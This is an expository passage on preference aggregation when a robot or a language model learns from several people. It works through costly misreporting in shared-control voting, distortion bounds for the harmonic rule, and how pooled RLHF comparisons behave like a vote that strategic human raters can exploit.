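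Carla again likes staples best, then pins, then clips. Their values to her are u₁, u₂ and u₃, which add up to one. Voting for clips never helps her, so she chooses between staples and pins.

| Ana and Ben vote for | If Carla votes for staples | If Carla votes for pins |
|---|---|---|
| The same product | That product wins | That product wins |
| Staples and pins | Staples win | Pins win |
| Staples and clips | Staples win | Three-way tie |
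| Pins and clips | Three-way tie | Pins win |

Only the last row gives her a reason to lie. A three-way tie is worth (u₁ + u₂ + u₃)/3 to her, which is one third whatever her preferences are, while a win for pins is worth u₂. To get it she has to make a pin instead of a staple, which costs her β(u₁ − u₂). She should therefore lie when

u₂ − 1/3 > β(u₁ − u₂)

If her values are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, lying gains her about 0.07 and loses her 0.1β, so she lies in an ordinary vote but not at β = 1. If they are 0.48, 0.46 and 0.06, lying gains her about 0.13 and loses her only 0.02β, so she keeps lying until β exceeds 6.

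Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, citing a geometric argument, report what share of all possible preferences makes such a lie possible. A reconstruction of the argument gives the share for every β. All the ways of dividing one unit of value among three products form a triangle with a corner for each product. The six possible rankings of the products cut it into six equal triangles, so it is enough to consider the one that matches Carla's ranking. Its corners are (1, 0, 0), where she cares only about staples, (1/2, 1/2, 0), where she likes staples and pins equally and clips not at all, and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), where she is indifferent.

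The preferences for which a lie exactly breaks even lie on a straight line. It passes through the corner of indifference, because there both sides of the inequality are zero. It leaves Carla's piece through the opposite side, on which u₃ = 0. Putting u₂ = 1 − u₁ into the break-even condition gives the crossing point:

u₁ = (2/3 + β) / (1 + 2β)

That side runs from u₁ = 1/2 to u₁ = 1, and lying pays between 1/2 and the crossing point. This stretch is 2u₁ − 1 of the side's length, which simplifies to

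1 / (3(1 + 2β))

The line cuts Carla's piece into two triangles that share a corner and have the same height, so the lying region's share of the area equals the stretch's share of the side. This share is 1/3 at β = 0 and 1/9 at β = 1, which matches the figures in Fickinger, Critch and colleagues. The earlier paper by Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues gives 1/9 as the share of preferences that leave room for a lie in an ordinary vote but not in a vote by demonstration. That is inconsistent with these figures, because the difference between 1/3 and 1/9 is 2/9.

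The share never reaches zero, and it falls below one per cent only when β exceeds about 16. It also overstates how often anybody would lie, because Carla can gain from lying only when Ana and Ben split their votes between pins and clips. If each of them is equally likely to vote for any product, that happens two times in nine. On that assumption, Carla would have a profitable lie in about 7 per cent of ordinary votes and 2.5 per cent of votes at β = 1, provided she can guess how the other two will vote.

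Such a lie may even help the group. A three-way tie gives the three people a total of 1 on average. If pins are worth 0.6 to Ben, 0.4 to Carla and 0.2 to Ana, Carla's lie raises the total to 1.2. With other values, the lie could lower the total.

### What a very small cost can do

Voting theorists have studied people who lean only slightly towards honesty. With at least three voters, an ordinary vote can have an absurd equilibrium in which everybody votes for the option they all like least. Nobody can gain by changing their vote, because one vote would not alter the result. In *Equilibria of Plurality Voting*, Elkind, Markakis and colleagues (2014) give each voter a bonus for voting honestly that is too small to outweigh any change in the result. In every equilibrium of their model, each voter votes either for their favourite or for an option that wins or ties for first place.

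The bonus does not deter lies that change the result. According to *A Local-Dominance Theory of Voting Equilibria* (2014), it removes many unreasonable equilibria but sometimes leaves no equilibrium. If honest voting would give the winner a lead of at least two votes, it is an equilibrium with or without the bonus, because no single voter can overturn that lead.

Auctions show a similar pattern. In *Pre-auction strategic communication* (2026), a bidder sends the seller a message about how much he values the item, and the seller designs the auction accordingly. A small cost of lying makes bidders with low valuations tell the truth, since they have nothing to gain from lying. Bidders with high valuations still gain more from the auction than the lie costs them, and they all send the same message.

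In the three-person vote, lying likewise remains worthwhile for nearly a third of preferences when β is close to zero. In Elkind and colleagues' voting model, everyone who lies loses the same bonus, whereas in the shared-control game, the amount Carla loses by lying depends on how much she prefers one of her two favourites to the other. People who barely mind which of their favourites wins lose the least by lying.

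### Collegial mechanisms

Fickinger, Critch and colleagues extend the idea from single picks to whole demonstrations. Each person i now chooses the demonstration τᵢ that maximises

βRᵢ(τᵢ) + E[Rᵢ(g(τᵢ, τ₋ᵢ))]

The first term is what the person gains from the demonstration itself, and the second is what they expect to gain from the robot's later behaviour. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues express the same balance with a weight of α on demonstrations and 1 − α on what follows, so β = α/(1 − α). β rises with more demonstrations and falls with more work by the robot.

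Fickinger, Critch and colleagues call a procedure *collegial* if people earn enough of their reward through their own actions. They claim that if rewards are whole numbers no greater than B, every procedure is straightforward once β > B. For rewards that need not be whole numbers, they require β > B/ε, where ε is again the smallest gap between the highest reward and any lower one. With B = 1 and ε = 0.1, β has to exceed 10. The claim covers every rule g a designer might choose, however sensitive it is to small changes in a demonstration.

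They also returned to the gridworld in which one person had biased the robot's pooled learning. They computed that person's best demonstration for a range of weights β, with the partner staying honest. Once β exceeded 100, honesty was the best response, and the robot achieved significantly higher social welfare.

Their solver weighs β times the reward from the demonstration against a squared distance between feature counts, not against another reward. Over 40 steps those counts can differ by dozens, which can bring the squared distance into the hundreds or thousands, so a large β may be needed just to put the two terms on a similar scale. The threshold therefore doesn't mean that a demonstration has to matter a hundred times as much as everything the robot does later. The experiment supports the direction of the effect, but we can infer little from its threshold about how much a real task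 would have to matter to the person demonstrating it.

### Where the guarantees fail

The objections that follow do not come from the papers. They come from testing the general claims on small examples.

The bound β > B compares the wrong quantities when a demonstration has many steps. B limits the reward for one step, but a person can lie in one step and gain over all the steps that the robot takes afterwards. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each demonstrate by making ten items. The robot treats each person's last item as a vote, then makes ten of the winning product, breaking ties alphabetically. Carla values a staple at 2, a pin at 1 and a clip at 0, so B is 2. Suppose also that β is 3.

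If Ana votes for clips and Ben for pins, an honest vote by Carla produces a tie, and the robot makes ten clips, which are worthless to her. If she instead makes a pin as her last item, she loses 3 but gains ten pins, worth 10. But if Ben votes for staples, she should vote for staples too. Her best demonstration depends on Ben's, so the procedure is not straightforward even though β is greater than B. For tasks with L steps and whole-number rewards, β has to exceed L × B (20 here) to be safe.

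The gap needs the same correction when rewards are not whole numbers. It should be measured between the best whole demonstration and the next best, because on a grid the highest reward may be out of reach at most steps, and the two best routes may differ in total reward by much less than ε. The original bounds compare the right quantities for single-step tasks, such as the three-person vote.

Even there, a person with tied favourites may have no strategy that is best whatever the others do. If Ana likes clips and pins equally, she loses nothing by showing the robot either, however large β is. When Ben shows pins and Carla shows staples, Ana should show pins to make sure that pins win. If Ben shows clips instead, she should show clips. This is fairly harmless, because she always shows the robot one of her true favourites.

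Ties can also reduce what a person loses by telling a real lie. Under plurality voting with shared control, changing a vote takes false turns for half of T only if the person has a single favourite. Suppose the robot offers five products, and Carla values three of them at 0.26, the fourth at 0.22 and the fifth at 0. If C is 0.26 and ε is 0.04, 14 turns would be enough to keep her honest if she had a single favourite. With three, she can use the 14 turns to make three of each favourite and five of the fourth product, which then counts as her vote. She loses 0.20 over the five false turns, but gains 0.22 if her vote makes the fourth product win instead of the fifth. Keeping someone with k equal favourites honest takes more than (k + 1)C/ε turns, which for Carla means more than 26.

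The most serious gap arises when people can watch one another. In the bandit apprentice game, people's strategies can depend on everything that has happened so far, and everyone earns a reward on every turn, including other people's. Suppose Ana values clips at 0.6, pins at 0.4 and staples at 0, and she and Ben alternate. Ben makes a clip whenever Ana has just made a pin, and a staple whenever she has just made a clip. Making a pin instead of a clip earns Ana 0.2 less on her own turn but 0.6 more on Ben's next turn. She therefore does best by making pins throughout, and the robot concludes that pins are her favourite.

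A strategy is dominant only if it is best against every strategy Ben might use, so one exception is enough to break the guarantee. Ben could plausibly behave this way if pins are his favourite, since he and Ana would simply be trading favours. Even if people earned rewards only from their own turns, Ana could use one early pin as a signal, and Ben could change his vote in response. Hiding everyone's turns until all have finished would prevent this, but that is hard to arrange for a robot that works in a shared room. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues avoid the problem in their model because each person chooses a complete demonstration without reacting to the others.

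### Designing around lies instead of preventing them

Economists have long studied people who can misreport their preferences at a cost. In *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs*, Kephart (2017) writes c(θ, θ̂) for the cost to a person of type θ of passing for type θ̂. In standard mechanism design, which studies how to set rules for people with private information, this cost is always zero. In *partial verification*, it is either zero or infinite. For instance, a customer of an online marketplace can pretend to have arrived later than she did, but not earlier. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues describe their model as a soft version of partial verification, in which every lie is possible but larger lies cost more.

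When lying is free, designers need to consider only rules under which people tell the truth, because such rules can achieve anything that other rules can. This is the revelation principle. It can fail when lying is costly, as Kephart shows with an example in which Pam wants to sell a crate of produce to Beth. The crate is fresh, decent or rotten, and Beth wants to accept it unless it is rotten. She can judge it only by its appearance, which Pam can improve with dyes and scents. It costs Pam 10 to make decent produce look fresh, 10 to make rotten produce look decent, and 30 to make rotten produce look fresh. A sale is worth 20 to her.

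If Beth accepts everything that looks fresh or decent, Pam will spend 10 to make a rotten crate look decent and sell it. Beth should instead accept only what looks fresh. Pam then won't disguise rotten crates, because making them look fresh would cost more than the sale is worth, but she will spend 10 to make a decent crate look fresh. Beth gets exactly the crates she wants, which she couldn't do under any rule that led Pam to leave her crates alone.

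A designer who insists that everybody operate the robot honestly could likewise miss a better procedure that expects and allows for some exaggeration. But finding one is hard. Kephart notes that without the revelation principle, deciding whether any rules can produce a desired result is in general NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. He also sets out the conditions on the costs of misreporting under which designers can still consider only truthful rules. Kephart and Conitzer (2021) published a version of these results in a journal article with the same title.

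*Score-based mechanisms* (2024) maintains that the revelation principle does apply when misreporting is costly, in the form the economist Roger Myerson gave it in 1982. The two positions are compatible. In Myerson's form, people first state their type at no cost, and the mechanism then recommends which costly signal to send. Pam would truthfully tell Beth that her crate is decent, and Beth would recommend the dye. Kephart accepts that a version of this works but considers it of little use to designers, who still have to work out which signal to recommend to each person.

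### A robot that pays in sweets

All these models assume that people get something they value from operating the robot. *RoboCrowd* (Mirchandani, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tried this with a real machine. For two weeks, the researchers placed a two-armed robot near a university café and let passers-by control it by moving a second pair of arms. Visitors could make it pick up a sweet, bring it to a hatch, and keep it. The researchers recorded the movements as training data, collecting over 800 recordings from more than 200 volunteers.

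When two tasks were of the same type but offered different sweets, visitors spent up to twice as much time on the one with the sweet they preferred. A designer could therefore learn something about people's tastes from how they used the robot, without asking them or paying them money. However, the study was about collecting data, and visitors had little reason to mislead the robot because it was not going to choose sweets for them later.

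However, visitors also spent up to four times as long on the more engaging tasks when the sweet was the same. Their behaviour partly reflected enjoyment of operating the robot, which would not apply to sweets it fetched on its own. The formula of Fickinger, Critch and colleagues uses the same reward function Rᵢ for the demonstration and for the robot's later behaviour. If people's preferences differ between the two, a penalty for lying encourages them to show what they enjoy doing with the robot, rather than what they want it to do later. A colleague who enjoys making staples but never uses them would operate the workshop robot honestly and still teach it to make the wrong thing.

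## The welfare lost when people show only their favourites

Suppose people operate the robot honestly and want it to make the same things later that they make themselves. The robot may still choose badly for the group, because it sees only what each person likes best. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues give a small example that fits the workshop. Ana and Ben value one item of each product as follows:

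| | Clips | Pins | Staples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Pins would give Ana and Ben the highest total welfare, but Ana makes only clips and Ben makes only staples, so the robot never sees either of them choose pins.

### Why watching for longer does not help

The usual measure of such losses is *regret*, the difference between the average welfare per person that the best option would have given and what the group got, added up over all turns. A pin gives Ana and Ben 0.4 on average, and a clip or a staple gives them 0.3, so each clip or staple adds 0.1 to the regret.

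Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues prove that a robot with one user who never errs can have zero regret by copying that person. With several users, the constant loss from the previous section can make regret grow in proportion to the number of turns.

To see why, suppose Ana valued clips at 1, Ben valued staples at 1, and each valued everything else at 0. They would behave exactly as they do now, but pins would be worthless to both. A robot that chose pins would lose 0.5 of average welfare per turn with these users, while a robot that chose clips or staples loses 0.1 per turn with the real Ana and Ben.

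The robot could hedge by choosing at random. If it makes pins one time in six, it loses about 0.083 per turn with either pair, and any other probability loses more with one of them. Over 1,000 turns, that adds up to a regret of about 83. Watching for longer would not help, since the two pairs always behave the same way.

The robot could learn how much Ana likes pins only from her mistakes, and careful people make few of them. Under the noisy-choice model, she makes a pin on about 26 per cent of her turns with λ = 5, about once in 56 turns with λ = 20, and about once in 22,000 with λ = 50.

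### What the honest turns cost

Under plurality voting with shared control, people act honestly if each has more than 2C/ε turns. Here C is 0.6 and ε is 0.2, so each person needs seven turns. Ana makes seven clips and Ben makes seven staples, which loses 1.4 of average welfare over the 14 turns. Their votes then tie, so the robot makes a clip or a staple, neither of which is the best option. A robot that ignored them and picked products at random would have lost less per item, because a random item is worth 0.33 to them on average.

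The welfare loss grows if the robot has more to do afterwards. If it will make 90 items, each person needs more than 540 turns beforehand to stay honest. With 541 turns each, Ana and Ben would lose about 108 in average welfare while they operated the robot. Choosing pins rather than clips for the 90 items would gain only 9.

In this example, the extra turns don't make Ana and Ben any more honest. Suppose each could cast a single vote without giving anything up, and the robot broke ties at random. If Ben votes for staples, Ana expects 0.3 from voting for clips and 0.2 from voting for pins. If Ben votes for pins, she expects 0.5 from voting for clips and 0.4 from voting for pins. She should vote for clips either way, and Ben should vote for staples by the same reasoning. But if both voted for pins, each would get 0.4 instead of 0.3.

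This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves both worse off. When Ana makes a clip instead of a pin on her turn, she gains 0.2 and Ben loses 0.4, and Ben's turns have the same structure. Trading favours, which undermined the guarantee of honesty in the previous section, would help here. If Ana and Ben each agreed to make pins for as long as the other did, they would lose nothing during their turns and the robot would learn to make pins. In a larger group, though, two people could also trade favours in ways that harm everyone else.

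### A procedure that draws out the whole ranking

Fickinger, Critch and colleagues propose a different procedure that gets people to show their lower choices too. It has up to M rounds, one for each option:

1. In round t, each person in turn picks an option.
2. If the person has not picked that option before, the robot makes it and adds 1/t to its score. If they have, the robot makes nothing and adds nothing.
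3. After the round, the robot stops with probability 1 − 2^(−1/M) and chooses its final action completely at random, ignoring the scores.
4. If it gets through all M rounds without stopping, it draws its final action with probabilities proportional to the scores.

The stopping probability makes the two endings equally likely. With three options, the robot stops after any given round with probability 0.206, so the chance that it continues all three times is 0.794³, or one half. With M options, the chance of continuing M times is also one half. The earlier paper by Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues gives the stopping probability as 2^(−1/M), presumably by mistake. With that value and three options, the robot would use the scores less than one per cent of the time.

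Ana can't keep making clips, because the robot ignores a repeated choice. She can only choose the order in which she makes the three products. Since the process may stop after any round, she should start with her favourite. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues also assume that people prefer to get rewards sooner.

If Ana and Ben both go through their products in order of preference, the scores are as follows:

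| | Clips | Pins | Staples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points from Ana | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Points from Ben | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Score | 4/3 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Chance in the final draw | 4/11 | 3/11 | 4/11 |

The expected total is 0.6 plus 0.2 times the chance of pins. This is about 0.655 for the score-based draw, about 0.667 for the completely random one, and 0.66 for the procedure as a whole. Making pins would have given 0.8. Both people have shown the robot that pins are their second choice, yet it makes pins less often than if it had ignored both people's choices. This happens because the points fall steeply at the top of the ranking. A product loses half a point by dropping from first place to second but only a sixth by dropping from second to third, so one first place and one third place score more than two second places.

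The procedure does lose less welfare during learning. Ana and Ben lose 0.2 of average welfare in the first round and nothing in the second, when both make pins. They lose another 0.2 in the third, which they reach 63 per cent of the time. The expected loss is 0.33, compared with 1.4 for seven turns each. But if the robot then made many items and repeated the draw for each, it would keep losing about 0.07 per item, so its regret would still grow in proportion to time.

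### Skipping the last option

Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues state that the procedure gives people an incentive to share their true rankings, but the rule about repeated choices can undermine this incentive. By the third round, Ana has only staples left to make. Making one gives her nothing and adds a third of a point to the product she likes least. If she picks clips again instead, the robot makes nothing and staples get no points from her. If Ben makes his last item, her expected value from the score-based draw then rises from 0.33 to 0.36.

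Ben can do the same. If both skip, all three products score 1, and each person expects 0.333 from the draw rather than 0.327. Skipping is therefore harmless here, and the robot can still infer each person's ranking from the product they left out. Designers could also remove the incentive to skip by dividing each person's unused points equally among the products that person has not shown. Ana would then give staples a third of a point whether she made one or not.

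### How much welfare a procedure can lose

The example shows only what happens with one set of preferences. To judge a procedure in general, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues use *distortion*, a measure from voting theory that other researchers have since applied to the training of language models. It is the best achievable total welfare divided by the total that the procedure achieves, for whatever preferences make this ratio largest:

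distortion = max over R of [ maxₐ Σᵢ Rᵢ(a) / E Σᵢ Rᵢ(a_robot) ]

Here a_robot is the robot's final action, and E averages over the random draws. A distortion of 1 means the group gets the most welfare it could have had, and a distortion of 4 means it may get only a quarter of that. For Ana and Ben, the ratio is 0.8/0.66, or about 1.21, but some other preferences make it larger. The measure covers only the final action, so it leaves out what people gain or lose while they operate the robot.

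Fickinger, Critch and colleagues bound the distortion of their procedure at O(√(M log M)), meaning that it grows no faster than a constant times √(M log M) as the number of options, M, rises. The bound comes from *Optimal social choice functions* (Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues, 2015), which studies voters who submit rankings. Half the time, the rule in that paper picks an option uniformly at random. The other half, it picks an option with probability proportional to its *harmonic score*, in which each voter gives 1/k points to their k-th choice. The shared-control procedure runs this rule without asking anyone for a ranking.

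The proof depends on unit-sum normalisation, which makes each person's values add up to 1. If someone ranks an option k-th, the k − 1 options above it are worth at least as much to them, so the option is worth at most 1/k. An option's total welfare therefore can't exceed its score. If the best option has a high score, the score-based draw picks it reasonably often. If its score is low, its welfare is low too, and a uniformly random choice, which gives each person 1/M on average, isn't much worse. Boutilier and colleagues set the boundary between high and low scores so that the distortion is at most 2√(M(ln M + 1)).

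This argument also holds when last choices are skipped. A person's last choice is worth at most 1/M to them, so the missing points change the bound by at most a constant factor.

Without the normalisation, no rule could guarantee a distortion much below M. If every option were somebody's favourite, one of them would have at most a 1/M chance of winning, and its supporter might value it more than everyone else values all the options put together.

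### What rankings leave out

Even with the normalisation, every rule that uses only rankings has a distortion of at least the order of √M. An example with 100 people and 100 options illustrates the proof by Boutilier and colleagues. The people form ten groups of ten, each with a different favourite. Under any rule, at least one of these favourites has at most a 10 per cent chance of winning. Suppose its supporters care about nothing else, while the other 90 people value every option equally, at 0.01. That favourite is then worth 10.9 in total and every other option 0.9. The rule therefore achieves at most 1.9 on average, and the favourite is worth at least about 5.7 times as much.

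Rules that always pick a definite winner do much worse. According to *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025), their distortion grows at least with the square of the number of options. With three options, a plurality vote can have a distortion of 5.5. Suppose slightly more than a third of people vote for clips but value all three products equally. Another third care only about pins, and the rest vote for staples but like pins just as much. Clips win, although pins are worth about 5.5 times as much to the group.

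A bound on growth says little about a workshop with a handful of products. Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Aspects of Distortion*, computed exact worst cases for small numbers of options:

| Rule | 3 options | 4 options | 5 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible draw based on rank scores | 1.87 | 2.19 | 2.47 |
| Draw by harmonic scores alone | 1.99 | 2.35 | 2.68 |
| Half harmonic, half completely random | 2.28 | 2.75 | 3.17 |
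| Favourite of a randomly chosen person | 2.16 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| Best rule found that picks the highest score | 5.50 | 8.33 | 11.42 |

The values for the half-and-half rule, which the paper calls the "Golden Rule", match the version that Fickinger, Critch and colleagues use. With three options, its worst case is a group in which everyone wants the same product and nothing else. The rule makes that product only 44 per cent of the time, because half its choices don't depend on what people showed. A designer would do better to leave out the completely random half. With three options, it would even be safer to pick a person at random and make their favourite, which needs only one turn from each person.

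That advantage disappears as the number of options, M, grows. *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023) reports that the distortion of following a random person's favourite grows with M to the power 1.5. Showing more than a favourite therefore helps mainly when there are many options, but the number of rounds also grows with M.

Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2022) later closed the small gap between √(M log M) and √M in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*, with a rule whose distortion grows only as √M. The rule uses lotteries over representative committees, which are small sets of options chosen so that as many people as possible rank at least one member highly. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) shows that the harmonic rule keeps its √(M log M) bound when options arrive one at a time. The harmonic rule can adjust its choice with each arrival because a new option never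 makes an existing one more likely to win.

None of this would help the robot much with Ana and Ben. Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues prove that there is always a worst case in which each person likes their top few options equally and values the rest at zero. Checking these cases for Ana's and Ben's rankings gives the safest draw, which picks clips and staples with probability 3/7 each and pins with probability 1/7. It guarantees at least four sevenths of the best total. Making pins more often could fall below that share if Ana cares only about clips and Ben doesn't mind what he gets, and making them less often could do so if both like pins as much as their favourites. With their actual values, this draw gives a total of only 0.63, less than a completely random choice.

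Such caution may be excessive. Boutilier and colleagues call the worst-case model the least practical of the three they study. If designers know how people's values tend to be distributed, and have no reason to expect one option to be more popular than another, the best rule gives each rank a score equal to the average value of an option in that rank. When values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the scores are evenly spaced and the rule is the Borda count, which gives 2, 1 and 0 points for three options. The team's experiments suggest that such scoring rules typically lose very little welfare. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) also uses a less pessimistic measure. It averages over the random errors in people's rankings and takes the worst case only over populations of voters.

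### What operating the robot adds

The harmonic rule already rewards honesty when people announce their rankings. Each person hands out the same set of points (1, 1/2 and 1/3 here), so Ana controls a fixed share of the draw, and nothing Ben does affects how she should use it. If she gives 1 point to clips and 1/2 to pins, her points are worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.8 to her. Swapping the two would lower that to 0.7. Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues report that *Truthful and Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization in Multi-Winner Elections* (Bhaskar, Dani and Ghosh, 2018) pointed out that the harmonic rule is strategyproof and proved that no strategyproof rule can have a distortion that grows more slowly.

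The rule is consistent with Gibbard's 1978 theorem. It amounts to picking a person at random and then drawing from that person's ranking with fixed probabilities, so it is a mixture of unilateral procedures, which the theorem allows. *Truthful approximations to range voting* (2013) describes an optimistic reading of Gibbard's result, on which this class contains many reasonable procedures as well as dictatorships.

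A robot could therefore ask Ana and Ben for their rankings and get the same bound without making any items first. Letting them operate the robot increases the loss from lying. Under the half-and-half rule, Ana loses about 0.014 on average if she announces pins ahead of clips, and another 0.041 if she makes them in that order, because the process may stop before she makes a clip. That could matter for people who are careless about surveys but careful about what they make. But the extra loss shrinks as options are added, since the chance of stopping after any one round falls roughly in proportion to 1/M. Operating the robot also creates the incentive to skip the last option, which announcing a ranking doesn't.

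People's operation of the robot could be more useful if it showed how strongly they hold their preferences, which rankings leave out. Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues describe work on adding a few questions to a ranking, such as whether one option is worth at least twice as much to the person as another. With M options, on the order of log² M such questions are enough to keep the distortion below a constant that doesn't depend on M.

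People may find such questions hard to answer, but a robot could ask them by making real offers. Suppose it offers Ana five pins or three clips, and then one pin or twenty staples. She takes the pins both times, because five pins are worth 2 to her, three clips are worth 1.8, and staples are worth nothing. Ben takes the pins in the corresponding offers. Because each person's values add up to 1, these choices imply that a pin is worth at least 0.37 to each of them and at least 0.73 in total, while neither a clip nor a staple can be worth more than 0.66 in total. Pins are therefore best for the group, and the robot had to make only pins to learn this.

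A related approach is to check what people report. Fotakis, Tzamos and Zampetakis (2015), in *Who to Trust for Truthfully Maximizing Welfare?*, assume that a system can verify a few people's reports and ignore any that are false. The system can then get within any chosen percentage of the highest total welfare without using money, and the number of people it has to check does not depend on the size of the group. Workplaces rarely have a way to verify what someone wants. The closest substitute may be a record of what people chose when they had to give something up to get it.

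Once the robot uses such choices to decide whose wishes weigh more, people again have a reason to exaggerate. Ana could take the three clips to make her liking for them look stronger. She would lose 0.2 by doing so, and getting one clip instead of one pin at the end would gain her at most 0.2, so she can't benefit overall if the robot acts only once. If the robot makes 90 items afterwards, she could gain up to 18, and it would have to offer her 450 pins or 270 clips to keep her from exaggerating.

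## Language models trained or instructed by several people

Companies that build chatbots also have to learn what many people want and choose one way for the chatbot to behave. They first train a language model to predict text, then usually adjust it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from these labels to score any answer, and the developers train the language model to produce answers that score well. Like apprenticeship learning, RLHF infers preferences and then optimises for them, but the raters judge behaviour instead of demonstrating it.

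### How pooled comparisons become a vote

Reward models usually rely on the noisy-choice model. When a rater compares two answers, y and z, it gives

P(rater prefers y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z))))

where r is the score. This two-option version is called the Bradley–Terry model. Developers normally pool everybody's labels and fit one function r.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that when raters disagree, the best fit makes each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. Fitting to pooled demonstrations similarly reproduces their average feature counts. If all pairs come up equally often and each answer can have any score, the scores rank the answers by the share of comparisons they win, as a Borda count would.

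Suppose five raters rank a long, a medium and a short answer from best to worst. Three rank them long, medium, short, and the other two rank them medium, short, long.

| Answer | Wins against long | Wins against medium | Wins against short | Share of all its comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Medium | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Short | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The medium answer scores highest, 0.31 above the long answer and 1.55 above the short one. According to these scores, a rater would prefer the long answer to the medium one 42 per cent of the time, but 60 per cent of raters actually do, because no single scale fits all three comparisons.

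The medium answer may well be the best choice for the group, since nobody ranks it last. But the developers never decided to favour compromises over majorities, and a small change in how they process the data would change the winner. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers replace the labels for each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the scores. The long answer would then win, because it beats each of the others by three to two. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), training also follows the majority when only one rater labels each comparison, presumably because the only label is also the majority label.

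The result also depends on which answers the raters see. If the developers add three near-copies of the long answer, and raters have no consistent preference among the copies, each long answer wins 54 per cent of its comparisons and the medium one only 52 per cent. This could easily happen, because language models often produce many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, though somebody still has to define "close".

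Real reward models have to generalise to answers that nobody has rated, so they can't score each answer freely, and this constraint can produce worse errors. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model using a weighted sum of features will sometimes rank an answer above one that every rater prefers.

The optimisation step then amplifies small differences in score. Developers usually penalise the language model for moving far from its original behaviour. Under the standard penalty, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(s·r), where r is the answer's score and s is larger when the penalty is weaker. If the three answers were equally likely at first, the model gives the medium one 51 per cent of the time with s = 1 and 95 per cent with s = 10.

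All this concerns only the people who supplied the labels. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that if those people are an unrepresentative group of contractors, the trained model does not reflect society's preferences.

Raters who understand the rule can exploit it. Two of the three raters who like the long answer could claim to prefer the short answer to the medium one. This would cut the medium answer's share from 70 to 50 per cent, and the long answer would win with 60 per cent.

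### Raters who misreport

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study such behaviour formally. Each of N raters labels a fixed set of n comparisons. Rater i's reward for answer a to prompt s is wᵢ·φ(s, a), where φ lists d known features of the answer and wᵢ contains the rater's private weights on those features. An honest rater's labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with weights wᵢ. A strategic rater picks false weights and labels the comparisons as someone with those weights would.

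Let Dᵢ be rater i's honest labels, D̃ᵢ the labels that follow from some false weights, and D₋ᵢ everybody else's labels. Let π be the policy that training produces from all the labels, and Jᵢ(π) its average reward to rater i. The training method is strategyproof if

E[Jᵢ(π(Dᵢ, D₋ᵢ))] ≥ E[Jᵢ(π(D̃ᵢ, D₋ᵢ))]

for every rater, every set of false weights and every D₋ᵢ. The averages are over the random noise in rater i's labels, so the definition concerns the weights that a rater acts on, not whether each individual label is correct. A method is approximately strategyproof if no lie can gain more than a small amount. The aim is to maximise average welfare, W(π) = (1/N) Σᵢ Jᵢ(π).

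Kleine Buening and colleagues use two raters to show that existing methods fail this test. Suppose Ana cares only about technical detail, with weights (1, 0), and Ben cares only about plain language, with weights (0, 1). Answer A has features (1/2, 1/2) and answer B has (3/4, 0). A method that maximises total reward picks A, which is worth 1/2 to each of them. If Ana labels as though she disliked plain language, with weights (1, −1), A appears to be worth 0 to her and B 3/4. The method then picks B, which raises Ana's reward to 3/4 and lowers Ben's to 0. The same lie can also work against a method that maximises the smallest reward, for instance if Ben's weights are (1/2, 1/2).

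One liar can also destroy nearly all the group's welfare. In another example, all raters but one care slightly about a feature that only answer A has. The remaining rater gets a tiny benefit from answer B, which is rich in a third feature that nobody cares about. If this rater claims to care intensely about that third feature, the method picks B. The lie works because the others' weights are so small that one person's claim can outweigh their sum. Rescaling everybody's weights to the same length would stop this lie, but not Ana's.

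### The price of honest labels

Kleine Buening and colleagues next ask how much welfare a method must give up to be strategyproof. They state that, in the worst case, the policy π̂ that a strategyproof method produces satisfies

W(π*) − W(π̂) ≥ (N − 1)/N and W(π̂)/W(π*) ≤ 1/N

where π* is the best policy for the group and the best possible average reward is 1. With ten raters, a strategyproof method may achieve only a tenth of the best welfare, and with 100 raters only a hundredth. More labels do not help.

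Their proof uses a group of N raters, each with a different favourite answer worth 1 to that rater. They share a second choice worth almost 1 to everyone, and all other answers are worth almost nothing. Picking the shared second choice gives an average value of nearly 1, while picking any favourite gives about 1/N. According to the proof, which relies on Gibbard's 1978 theorem, a strategyproof method can only mix dictatorships with choices from fixed pairs, so it hardly ever picks the shared answer when there are many others.

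That step leaves out the harmonic rule, which is also strategyproof and sometimes picks a person's second choice. With 100 raters and 1,000 possible answers, the harmonic rule would pick the shared answer about 7 per cent of the time, well above the bound of 1 per cent. The bound can still hold for this rule if the example is changed so that each rater ranks many private favourites above the shared answer, because the rule then rarely picks it.

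The bound also holds only when there are many possible answers. If there were only three, a system that ignored the raters and picked one at random would be strategyproof and achieve at least a third of the best welfare, provided that no answer has a negative value. Language models can give a vast number of answers, so the bound is relevant to them. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) takes training for one randomly drawn rater as its main example of a strategyproof procedure. This method guarantees 1/N of the best welfare.

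### Taking the median instead of the sum

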